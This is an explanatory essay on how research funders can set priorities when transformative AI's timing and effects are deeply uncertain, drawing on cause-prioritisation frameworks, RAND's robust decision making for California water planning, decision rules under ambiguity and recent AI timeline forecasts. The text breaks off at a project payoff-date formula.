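# How to set research priorities under deep uncertainty about transformative AI's effects

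## Research priorities, transformative AI and deep uncertainty

Setting research priorities means deciding which questions receive money and researchers' time. Governments, foundations and institutes mostly assume that the world will be much the same when a study ends as when it began. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would make that assumption false. Nobody knows when it will come, how much it will change, or which problems it will ease or worsen.

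Suppose a foundation that works on a tropical disease can afford one new project. It could fund a ten-year field study of a treatment programme in several hundred villages, or a one-year policy study of how the health ministry buys medicines. Or it could train a dozen generalist researchers with some statistics, economics and biology, who could work on whatever question matters later. The foundation would learn most from the field study if the next ten years resemble the last ten. But in that time AI systems might find a better drug, the ministry might reorganise its clinics around AI, or little might change. The foundation can expect to learn less from the policy study, but that study would finish before much can change. The generalists can switch subjects, which is worth a lot unless AI takes over their kind of work.

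### How funders rank problems

Funders who want to compare very different problems often look at three factors. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much progress extra money would buy. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already gets, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), illustrates neglectedness with two diseases. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but draws about a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Cancer research therefore gets about twelve times as much money per death. This gap is a good reason to look into tuberculosis research, though it doesn't prove that the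 next dollar would do more good there.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned these factors into quantities that one can multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has different names for two of them (scale for importance, solvability for tractability), but the idea is the same:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

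The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar. To use invented figures for the foundation, suppose the disease causes the loss of one million years of healthy life a year, all funders together spend $10 million a year on it, and doubling that sum would solve 1% of the problem. Another $10 million would then save 10,000 healthy years, or one for every $1,000.

Real problems differ on these factors by multiples in the thousands, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale and adds the scores instead of multiplying. Two more points represent a tenfold difference. The foundation's disease gets 8 for scale, 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, for a total of 20. By 80,000 Hours' own very rough conversion, this means that one more person working on the problem saves about 100 healthy years of life per year.

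Research may fail, so the estimate also needs to account for chance. This is usually done with expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a project that will certainly solve a tenth of it, while granting that a cautious funder may not value the two equally. Suppose the field study is worth 100 units if its results are still usable when it reports and nothing if they are not, and the policy study is worth 40 units either way. If the chance that the field results stay usable is 0.6, the field study has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60 and is the better choice. If the chance is 0.3, its expected value is 30 and the policy study is better. The two options tie at 0.4, so the choice depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.4, which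 is mostly a judgement about AI.

### What AI does to the three factors

AI could raise or lower any of the factors. The table starts from the foundation's figure of one healthy year per $1,000 and changes one thing at a time. The figures are invented, like those above.

| What has changed by the time the project reports | Factor that moves | Healthy years per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1 |
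| A drug that AI systems designed removes 90% of the disease | Importance | 0.1 |
| Economic upheaval weakens the clinics and the disease doubles | Importance | 2 |
| The project's method no longer fits the health system, and doubling the money solves 0.1% of the problem | Tractability | 0.1 |
| AI tools make fieldwork far cheaper, and doubling the money solves 10% | Tractability | 10 |
| Donors with new AI fortunes raise total spending to $100 million | Neglectedness | 0.1 |

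These shifts are large compared with the precision claimed for the method. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. Two tenfold shifts in the wrong direction would erase that difference.

AI might also do the research itself, later and for less money. This possibility is easy to miss because the formula has no term for dates. If AI systems will be able to answer the foundation's question eight years from now, a ten-year study of the same question adds nothing, while a one-year study provides the answer seven years earlier. The foundation should then count as importance only the good that comes from having the answer early.

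Funders faced some of this instability long before they worried about AI. Coefficient Giving now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, because it found tractability hard to judge over the medium term. A field that looks hopeless in year two can make progress by year five. Coefficient Giving gives the example of the American campaign to allow more housing, which it backed early and which has since won major legislation in New York and California. A field can also stop being neglected quickly. Philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning, which kills over 1.5 million people annually, until Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024 that paid out $42 million in its first year. If the return on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, as 80,000 Hours thinks is roughly true, tripling the spending cuts that return to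 a third.

80,000 Hours admits that it has no general solution for future shifts of this kind. It avoids giving extremely low scores for neglectedness and tries to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are today. It also says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, because scoring it means anticipating the future. This advice is workable when funding changes gradually, but it helps a foundation much less when the possible change has no agreed date, size or direction.

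### Four things nobody knows about AI

Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify how the systems work or whether they resemble a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, so a forecast date for AGI is not automatically a date for a transformed economy. A transition on this scale also doesn't wipe out everything that came before. Countries, religions and political systems survived the Industrial Revolution, so funders can't simply assume that transformative AI will undo what they achieve before it arrives.

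The most discussed uncertainty is when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasts differ by decades, which matters greatly for a ten-year study because the change could come in year three, before the study ends, or in year thirty, long after.

How quickly the world changes after advanced AI arrives is a separate question. AI systems could become able to design medicines in a single year, while villages still wait a decade for trials, factories, permits and nurses. In that case, the field study would keep much of its value even though the AI arrived early. The study would keep very little of its value if the rest of the economy moved as quickly as the software.

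The direction of AI's effect on a given problem is also uncertain. Cheap AI diagnosis might reach villages that never had a doctor, or it might draw money and staff towards cities with good networks. In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a talk on how to choose work that makes AI less dangerous, Cotton-Barratt set three conditions for a variable worth trying to change: people can affect it significantly, it significantly affects the chance of a good outcome, and they know which direction is good. He thought the amount of well-directed safety work was a good target and the arrival date of AI a bad one. The third condition is probably harder to meet in fields such as health or farming, where AI is one influence among many.

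The last source of uncertainty is factors that nobody has thought of. Planners of the Channel Tunnel had several passenger forecasts, but most left out low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not reached the predicted number of passengers. Better estimates of the variables in the models would not have fixed the forecasts, because the error came from factors the models left out. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) warn that factors very unlike today's, and hard to imagine from today's experience, may dominate the long-term future.

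Not every unknown about AI is worth a funder's time. Cotton-Barratt's useful test is whether one would want to do different work if the answer were different. He also gives a formula for comparing work aimed at two possible futures, in which the ratio of the work's values equals the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. Leverage is how much difference the work makes if that future comes about. If the foundation thinks a decade without transformative AI is twice as likely as a decade with it, but expects its money to do five times as much good in the decade with it, then work aimed at the less likely future is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 times as much. So a funder can reasonably prepare for something it does not expect to happen. But for AI, the foundation may lack solid grounds for estimating either ratio.

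### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished between chances one can calculate and those one can't. In 1921, Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases with known probabilities, such as a roulette wheel or a large pool of insured houses, and called the rest "uncertainty".

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the difference matters to how people choose. One of his examples is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Yet the same people prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference fits expected value only if they think black has a probability below one third, and the second only if they think the same of yellow. But black and yellow together make up two thirds of the urn, so both can't be below one third, and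 no single set of probabilities explains the two choices. These people seem to dislike ambiguity, Ellsberg's word for missing or unreliable information about the odds. Some theorists call the pattern a mistake, while others consider it a sensible response to not knowing.

Philosophers describe the same situation in terms of belief. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone who has watched the local weather for years may have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. An imprecise credence is a range or set of probabilities, used when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. For example, the foundation's credence that its field results will still be usable in ten years might be the range from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected value of the field study then runs from 20 to 70, which includes the policy study's 40, so expected value alone no longer ranks the two.

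Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert and colleagues define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The current definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* has the same three parts. In Ellsberg's urn only the proportions are unknown, since the player knows which colours can come out and what each one pays. The foundation faces all three problems. Its advisers disagree about the model, specifically whether cheap AI research leads to cheap medicine in villages. They have no agreed probabilities. Some board members care most about lives saved this year, while others want health institutions that last.

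Deep uncertainty doesn't force anyone to stop calculating expected values. A commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if you truly can't do better than give each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n*, then that is a legitimate distribution and you can calculate with it. But the answer depends on how you count the outcomes. If the foundation lists two ("AI makes the field study useless" and "it doesn't"), the study has a one-half chance of being useful and an expected value of 50, which is more than the alternative's 40. If it splits the bad outcome into "useless because of a new drug" and "useless because the clinics changed", the chance falls to one third and the expected value to about 33, which is less than 40, even though the foundation has learned nothing new. Being able to calculate an answer therefore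 doesn't settle whether to trust it, or whether people who disagree would accept it. Lempert and colleagues prefer to look for actions that do reasonably well across many scenarios, and some philosophers think the doubt can go as deep as cluelessness, where one has no adequate basis for saying which of two acts has the better total consequences.

The official range of AI futures is wide enough for all this to matter in practice. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The report takes four scenarios from work by the OECD. As the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises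 them, they range from capabilities stalling and systems staying unreliable to systems matching or surpassing people at the mental work in any job that can be done remotely. That would include a good part of the policy study. The scenarios only run to 2030, while a ten-year field study that the foundation starts in 2026 would report in 2036.

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's first assessment, warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The warning was about governments, but a foundation would probably also be making a poor choice if it postponed all three projects until it knew what AI will do.

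So the foundation has to choose now, and it needs answers to three questions. How should it rank problems and projects when AI may change every factor in the ranking? Can it consistently call the course of AI unpredictable and also forecast AI's effects on a particular field? Which decision rules help when nobody can agree on the probabilities?

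## Water planning in California: how decision analysts choose without agreed probabilities

Water agencies faced the last of these questions before funders did. They build treatment plants and pipelines that last for decades, and they used to size them by assuming that future weather would resemble past weather. Climate change has undermined that assumption, and there is no agreed forecast to replace it. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* notes that analysts have applied methods for deciding under deep uncertainty most often to water planning.

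The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves about 844,000 people in San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles. In 2005 it got slightly more than half of its water from the local groundwater basin, a third from imports and only about 1% from recycled wastewater. To keep up with a fast-growing population, it planned to pump 75% more groundwater and to use about 70,000 acre-feet of recycled water by 2025, more than six times as much as before. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The agency was confident that this plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it hadn't yet considered how the plan would perform in a different climate.

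RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports the results of testing the plan with robust decision making. In this method, analysts run a plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use them to improve it. They don't need to agree on probabilities before they start.

### Framing the choice

The work began with workshops for the agency's managers, which Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) documented in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*. Any study of this kind has to settle four things before a computer can help.

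| What the analysts had to settle | The water study's answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agency do? | Keep the 2005 plan, or add to it: more recycling, storm-water capture, efficiency, storage for dry years |
| What is uncertain? | Future weather, the effect of climate change on imports, how much rain seeps into the groundwater basin, how much water new housing uses, delays in the agency's own projects, future costs |
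| What connects actions to results? | A simulation of the region's water flows |
| What counts as success? | A low total cost of supplying water and covering shortages up to 2040 |

For the weather, the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined projections from 21 climate models. Summers in the region were virtually certain to be warmer by 2030, by 0.1 to 2 degrees Celsius. Winter precipitation might increase by roughly 10%, but was more likely to decrease, by up to 20%. The centre turned these ranges into hundreds of month-by-month weather sequences without anyone having to judge which was most likely.

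### Looking for the futures in which the plan fails

RAND's researchers then simulated the 2005 plan, unchanged, in 200 futures. Each future combined a weather sequence with a set of assumptions about the other factors. For each future, the simulation calculated the cost of supplying water and the cost of any shortages, which the researchers priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. In one future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost $1.9 billion, for a total of $5.3 billion.

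The researchers set a cost limit of $3.75 billion, which was within 20% of what the agency expected to pay if all its own assumptions held. The plan exceeded that limit in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Setting a limit like this is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. It suits a manager who will be blamed for running out of water but not for missing the cheapest plan.

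The agency needs more than a count of failures to know what to worry about. In the next step, which RAND calls scenario discovery, analysts use a statistical search to find the few conditions that the failures have in common. They want a simple description that fits most of the failures and few other futures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plan fails in 120 futures, and that rainfall drops by more than 10% in 100 futures, including 90 of those failures. The description "rainfall drops by more than 10%" then covers 75% of the failures and is right 90% of the time. Adding another condition would usually make the description right more often but cover fewer failures, so the analysts have to balance the two.

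For the agency, the search found three conditions that had to occur together: a large drop in rainfall, a large effect of climate change on imported water, and less natural seepage into the groundwater basin. This was much more useful than a general warning about the climate, because the agency can measure all three.

The researchers chose the 200 futures to cover the plausible combinations, without regard to how likely each one was. For this part of the work they also kept only futures in which rainfall declined, and the plan did well in the wetter ones they left out. Its failure in 120 of the 200 therefore doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing.

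### Revising the plan and comparing the results

The researchers compared nine plans. Five, including the original, fixed every action through 2040 at the start. Under the other four, which were adaptive, the agency tracks its reserve, the gap between the water it could supply and the water people want. If the reserve's five-year average falls below a set level, the agency invests in more efficiency and captures more storm water.

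Carrying out every improvement immediately removed almost all of the failures. But letting the original plan adapt, with no extra action at the start, cut them from about 120 to 30, a reduction that Lempert and Groves (2010) put at 72% in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*. They found that the agency could eliminate more than 80% of the costly outcomes if it also sped up its recycling programme and expanded a scheme for banking water underground, and left the other investments until the reserve ran low.

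The comparison also showed how the improvements differ, which a single forecast would have hidden. Banking water for dry years helps in a temporary drought but not if rainfall declines for good. Recycled water and storm water help in most climates.

Two features of the case make the method look slightly better than it is. The comparison was with a plan the agency would follow unchanged for 35 years. Real agencies revise their plans, as this one did in 2010, so the agency would have had some of the benefit of "adapting" anyway. The agency also expected local water and efficiency to be cheaper than imports, so acting early would save money as well as reduce risk, leaving mainly staff time and political goodwill to weigh against it. A foundation choosing between a field study and a policy study faces a harder choice, because whichever it picks, it gives up something valuable in some futures.

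The agency used RAND's results to explain its plans to partner agencies and the public, and later adopted the approach in its own planning. For the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), staff and local water managers assembled eight portfolios of projects and tested each in 106 climate scenarios. With no new projects, the region would be short by up to 27,900 acre-feet of water a year by 2040 in three quarters of the runs. Five of the portfolios show the pattern.

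| Main additions | Extra water or savings (acre-feet a year) | Shortfall by 2040 in three quarters of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored groundwater | 8,400 | Up to 12,500 |
| Recycled water, modest conservation | 32,500 | Up to 9,000 |
| Imported water, moderate conservation | 43,050 | Up to 11,000 |
| Recycled water, strong conservation | 64,867 | None |
| Imported and recycled water, moderate conservation | 70,850 | None |

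The two portfolios without a shortfall also add the most water, which partly explains the result. Volume doesn't explain all of it, though, because the portfolio that relied on imports added about 10,000 acre-feet more than the modest recycling portfolio and still left a bigger shortfall.

The region had enough water in the drought that began in 2012, which the agency credits to more than $500 million of local investment since 2000. Much of that investment must have been under way before RAND's study, so the drought is weak evidence that the method works. The drought years are better evidence that water planners need such a method, because even a five-year forecast of demand was too high by more than a third. In 2010 the agency expected the region's towns to use about 272,000 acre-feet in 2015, but they used about 200,000. A recession, new plumbing rules and people's response to the drought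 had all cut demand.

### The origin of the method and two of its relatives

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and have a computer search for futures in which it does badly, whereas they had usually predicted the future first and then looked for the best plan for that prediction. The book's main example was how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the twenty-first century, where a hundred-year forecast would be worthless. Lempert and his colleagues call an option robust if it does reasonably well across many scenarios, even if it is best in none of them. They also preferred strategies that later decision-makers could correct, because people in 2050 will know things that nobody knows now.

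Adaptive pathways, which Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed, make those later corrections part of the plan. The planner works out the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough, and maps which other actions would still be possible at that point. A signpost is something the planner monitors, and a trigger is the value at which the plan changes. In the first Inland Empire study, the five-year average reserve was the signpost and the set level was the trigger. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how analysts looked for good signposts by running the main planning model of the Metropolitan Water District, Southern California's big importer of water, through many thousands of combinations of assumptions. Miro (2022), in *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley*, picked out signposts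 that would show a neighbouring district when demand might exceed supply. Signposts are only useful if they warn early enough to act on. A five-year average is fine for groundwater, but if AI changed a health system within two years, a foundation relying on such an average would find out too late.

Info-gap analysis, from the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option falls short. For option *q* and a required result *r*, its robustness is

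robustness(*q*, *r*) = the largest error *h* for which the worst result of *q* is still at least *r*

The foundation's earlier choice was between a field study worth 100 units if its results stay usable and a policy study worth 40 either way. Its best estimate of the chance that the results stay usable was 0.6. If that estimate is too high by *h*, the field study's expected value is 100 × (0.6 − *h*). If the foundation needs an expected value of at least 30, the field study meets the requirement as long as *h* is no more than 0.3, and the policy study meets it however wrong the estimate is. If the foundation needs 50, only the field study can meet the requirement, and *h* can be at most 0.1. A higher requirement therefore leaves less room for error in the estimate. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that the method only examines values near a best estimate, when under deep uncertainty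 the truth may be far from it. The objection seems right to me, particularly for AI forecasts, since the answer would depend on whose estimate the foundation began with.

### One table and four rules

The foundation can't simulate 200 futures, but it can apply the same reasoning to a one-page table. Suppose it considers three scenarios for the next ten years. In "little change", clinics in 2036 work much as they do today. In "gradual transformation", AI alters drugs, diagnosis and staffing step by step. In "abrupt transformation", AI makes these changes within a year or two, before the field study is finished. The payoffs below are invented and replace the simpler figures of 100 and 40.

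| Option | Little change | Gradual transformation | Abrupt transformation | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long field study | 12 | 4 | 0 | 5.33 | 0 | 6 |
| Fast policy research | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.67 | 3 | 9 |
| General research capacity | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.00 | 2 | 5 |

If the foundation gives each scenario a probability of one third, the average is the expected value, and the field study is best.

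A more cautious board might use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are 0, 3 and 2, so the board would fund policy research. Maximin makes sense when a bad outcome would be ruinous, or when an opponent is choosing the scenario. Neither is true of a foundation with other projects. The rule also ignores every result except each option's worst, so it would still favour policy research if the field study were worth 1,200 under little change.

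An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that scenario. The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 12, 6 and 6. The regrets are therefore 0, 2 and 6 for the field study; 9, 1 and 0 for policy research; and 5, 0 and 4 for research capacity. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 6, 9 and 5 respectively, so the foundation would build research capacity by training generalists. This rule is appealing because it limits how far the foundation's choice can fall short of the best option in any of the three scenarios.

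The result of satisficing depends heavily on the pass mark the board sets. Only policy research passes in all three scenarios if the mark is 3. If the mark is 6, research capacity passes in two scenarios and each of the other options passes in one.

The nine numbers therefore support three defensible choices. If a foundation can divide its money and payoffs rise in proportion to spending, giving 60% to the field study and 40% to policy research yields 8.4, 4.4 and 2.4. The largest regret is then 3.6, lower than for any single project. But many projects can't be divided like this, since 60% of a field study may be too small to detect anything.

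### Turning a dispute about forecasts into one question

The table becomes more useful when the board stops asking which rule is correct and asks what it would have to believe to prefer one option. Take the field study and research capacity. Let *p* be the probability of little change. In that scenario the field study is ahead by 12 − 7 = 5. In the gradual scenario it is behind by 6 − 4 = 2, and in the abrupt scenario it is again behind by 2. So it has the higher expected value when

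5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 2/7, or about 29%

To choose between these two projects, board members only need to decide whether the chance of little change is above or below 29%. They don't need to agree on when transformative AI will arrive or how fast it will spread. A member who puts the chance of little change at 5% and one who puts it at 25% should both prefer research capacity to the field study. How the remaining probability divides between gradual and abrupt change doesn't matter, because the field study is worse than research capacity by the same amount in both cases.

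That last simplification depends on the numbers chosen here, and it no longer holds when policy research is included again. If the chance of little change is above 40%, the field study is the best of the three options, whatever the other probabilities are. Below 40%, the chance of an abrupt transformation matters too. For example, if the board thinks little change is 20% likely, it should choose policy research when it thinks an abrupt transformation is more than 32% likely, and research capacity otherwise. With three options, the board therefore has two questions to answer, which is still far fewer than it started with.

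All three options tie, at 4.8 each, when the probabilities are about 29%, 34% and 37%. The equal weights used above are very close to these, which is why the averages in the table were so close together. This is a good reason not to treat the difference between 5.33 and 5.00 as a finding.

If the board's credences run from, say, 15% to 50%, the threshold falls inside the range and the table can't show which project to choose. The board could pay for better forecasts if they would be worth the cost. Or it could regard both projects as permissible under the philosophical rule called maximality.

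### Objections

All of these rules depend on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose a board member thinks abrupt transformation is science fiction and has it removed. Maximin then selects research capacity, whose lowest payoff rises to 6, and minimax regret selects the field study, whose largest regret falls to 2. Both choices change, even though neither rule uses probabilities. Equal weighting is again sensitive to how the board counts scenarios. If the board lists abrupt transformation twice, policy research has the highest average, but maximin and minimax regret select the same options as they did with the original list.

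The choice depends just as much on the scores. If the field study were worth 10 under little change instead of 12, the threshold would rise from 29% to 40%. If some of its data were still useful after an abrupt transformation, raising its score there from 0 to 2, its largest regret would be 4 and it would win on that rule as well. Board members care about different things, so a sensible board would let each one fill in a table and check whether the choice changes.

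One flaw of minimax regret is that an option the foundation rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a partner offers a larger version of the field study, worth 14 under little change, 2 under gradual transformation and −1 under abrupt transformation, when the foundation would have to pay to close it down. The best possible payoff under little change is now 14, and the largest regrets become 6 for the original field study, 11 for policy research, 7 for research capacity and 7 for the larger study. Under the rule, the foundation should therefore switch from research capacity to the original field study because of an offer it will turn down. Defenders of the rule can say that the offer changed what the foundation stood to miss. But most people would find it odd to change an order from soup to salad because the restaurant also serves a fish dish they don't want.

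Bayesians think that a rational person always acts on some set of probabilities, and they argue that scenario methods assign probabilities too. Leaving a scenario out gives it a probability of zero, and choosing the plan that fails in the fewest futures treats every future as equally likely. For the agency's 2016 plan, for example, staff set aside results outside the range that 75% of the 106 climate runs covered, because preparing for outliers could be very expensive. That may be a reasonable way to control costs, but it treats the runs as equally likely and discards results that include the worst droughts. Bayesians would rather state such judgements openly, so that people can dispute them.

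The Bayesians are right that no one can list scenarios without some view of what is plausible. Their argument is much weaker against the way RAND's researchers used the method. They first found the conditions under which a plan would fail, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough to matter. This brings in probabilities late, and only where they affect the choice. The 2/7 threshold does the same, and it is an expected-value calculation that any Bayesian could accept. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the order of work. Leaving probabilities until late is useful when the parties distrust each other's forecasts, because they can often agree on what would make a plan fail before they agree on how likely it is.

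### Where AI differs from water

Everyone involved in the water study was prepared to trust its simulation. Water that flows into a basin either flows out or stays there, and the modellers could check their simulation against the region's records from 1980 to 2003. No similar rule connects better AI systems to better clinics, and there is no past case of transformative AI to check a model against. The foundation could build a simulation anyway and run it ten thousand times, but the results would mostly repeat the assumptions of whoever wrote it. The foundation would probably learn more from three or four short tables by people who disagree about how AI affects health care. If the same project does well in all of them, that is some evidence in its favour.

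The other difference is that the agency's demand forecast was wrong about a number already in the model, whereas AI could bring surprises of the Channel Tunnel kind, which have no column in the table. For example, someone might wipe out the insect that carries the disease, or the health ministry might hand its clinics to a private company that shares no data.

The foundation can add a column for "something else". It can't honestly fill in the values, but it can work out which values would change the decision. If it gives "something else" a probability of 20% and divides the other 80% equally among the three scenarios, the listed scenarios contribute 4.27 to the expected value of the field study and 4.00 to that of research capacity. Research capacity overtakes the field study if it is worth at least 1.33 units more in the unlisted futures, since 0.2 × 1.33 is about 0.27, the gap between the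 two. That is a small margin on a scale that goes up to 12, and people who can change subject are likely to be more useful in an unexpected future than a half-finished study of one treatment programme. On these figures, a modest allowance for surprises is enough to move the foundation from the field study to the generalists.

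## AI arrival dates: choosing between research that pays off soon and research that pays off late

The three scenarios in the foundation's table have no dates, but each of its projects has a payoff date, the time at which it begins to have its intended effect. A funder considering projects with late payoff dates needs some view of when transformative AI will arrive, even if that view is very uncertain.

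Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about how to plan when the arrival date of advanced AI is so uncertain. Ord is writing for people working to make AI's arrival go well, but most of his reasoning applies to any project that takes years. He thinks most people should have broad timelines (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive), with their probability spread over decades, because the evidence isn't good enough to pin down the date. People usually argue instead over whether timelines should be short or long.

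### The case for a wide range of dates

Ord's main argument starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. They have different knowledge from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of it. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates must believe that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. Yet when two equally capable people disagree, each turns out to have judged better about half the time.

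Ord also points out that experts known for one date often hold wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of his probability, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

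Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. An official who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and, by Kokotajlo's figures, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He suggests that a planner could reasonably mix the distributions of several experts by averaging their probabilities. If three experts put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60%, 20% and 10%, the mixture gives 30%.

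The argument works well against narrow ranges, but it is a weaker guide to where the middle of the range should be. An equal mixture treats all experts as equally reliable, and some may have better evidence or a better record.

### What the newest forecasts are about

Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. The earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026 they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. Much later dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Dates from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, fall in between. The Metaculus figures below are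 from July 2026.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including exam questions and a video game | August 2028 |
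| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
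| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Only Ord's row describes a transformed world, so the foundation can't simply put 2027 into its plans.

Ord chose his threshold to find the date by which a piece of work must have had its effect. One commenter on the essay objected that his examples of such a change, which include half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, are vague and might happen years apart. Ord replied that a more precise milestone would only create a second forecasting problem. If the milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, the date depends heavily on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and the planner still has to work out what that date means for everything else. This is a good reply for planning purposes, though the vague threshold makes his forecast hard to check.

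A forecast's assumptions matter too. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, stated in August 2026 that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner also has to allow for a deliberate slowdown. If the chance of a transformed world within five years is 50% at full speed and 20% with a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is one in three, the planner's figure is ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 20% = 40%. A slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary one in 2026 and several rival companies supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

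The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast is conditional on AI of this kind arriving, but the experts have some doubt that it will. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the implied chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40%.

Forecasts also change quickly. Eli Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median about a year and a half earlier, and by November 2026 he and all his co-forecasters each gave at least a 35% chance of arrival before 2028. The last change was mainly due to an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent research organisation, which estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95%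 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. So the model's range was too narrow, as Ord would have warned, and the error was at the early end. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias among most forecasters over the previous 18 months. A planner who takes Ord's advice should probably widen the range mostly by adding weight to the next few years. But one report about one company doesn't settle the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same evidence and still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

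### The payoff-date calculation

Ord's reasoning about a single project amounts to a short formula:

value of a project = value if it pays off in time × chance that AI has not transformed the world by the payoff date × multiplier for how neglected the work is now

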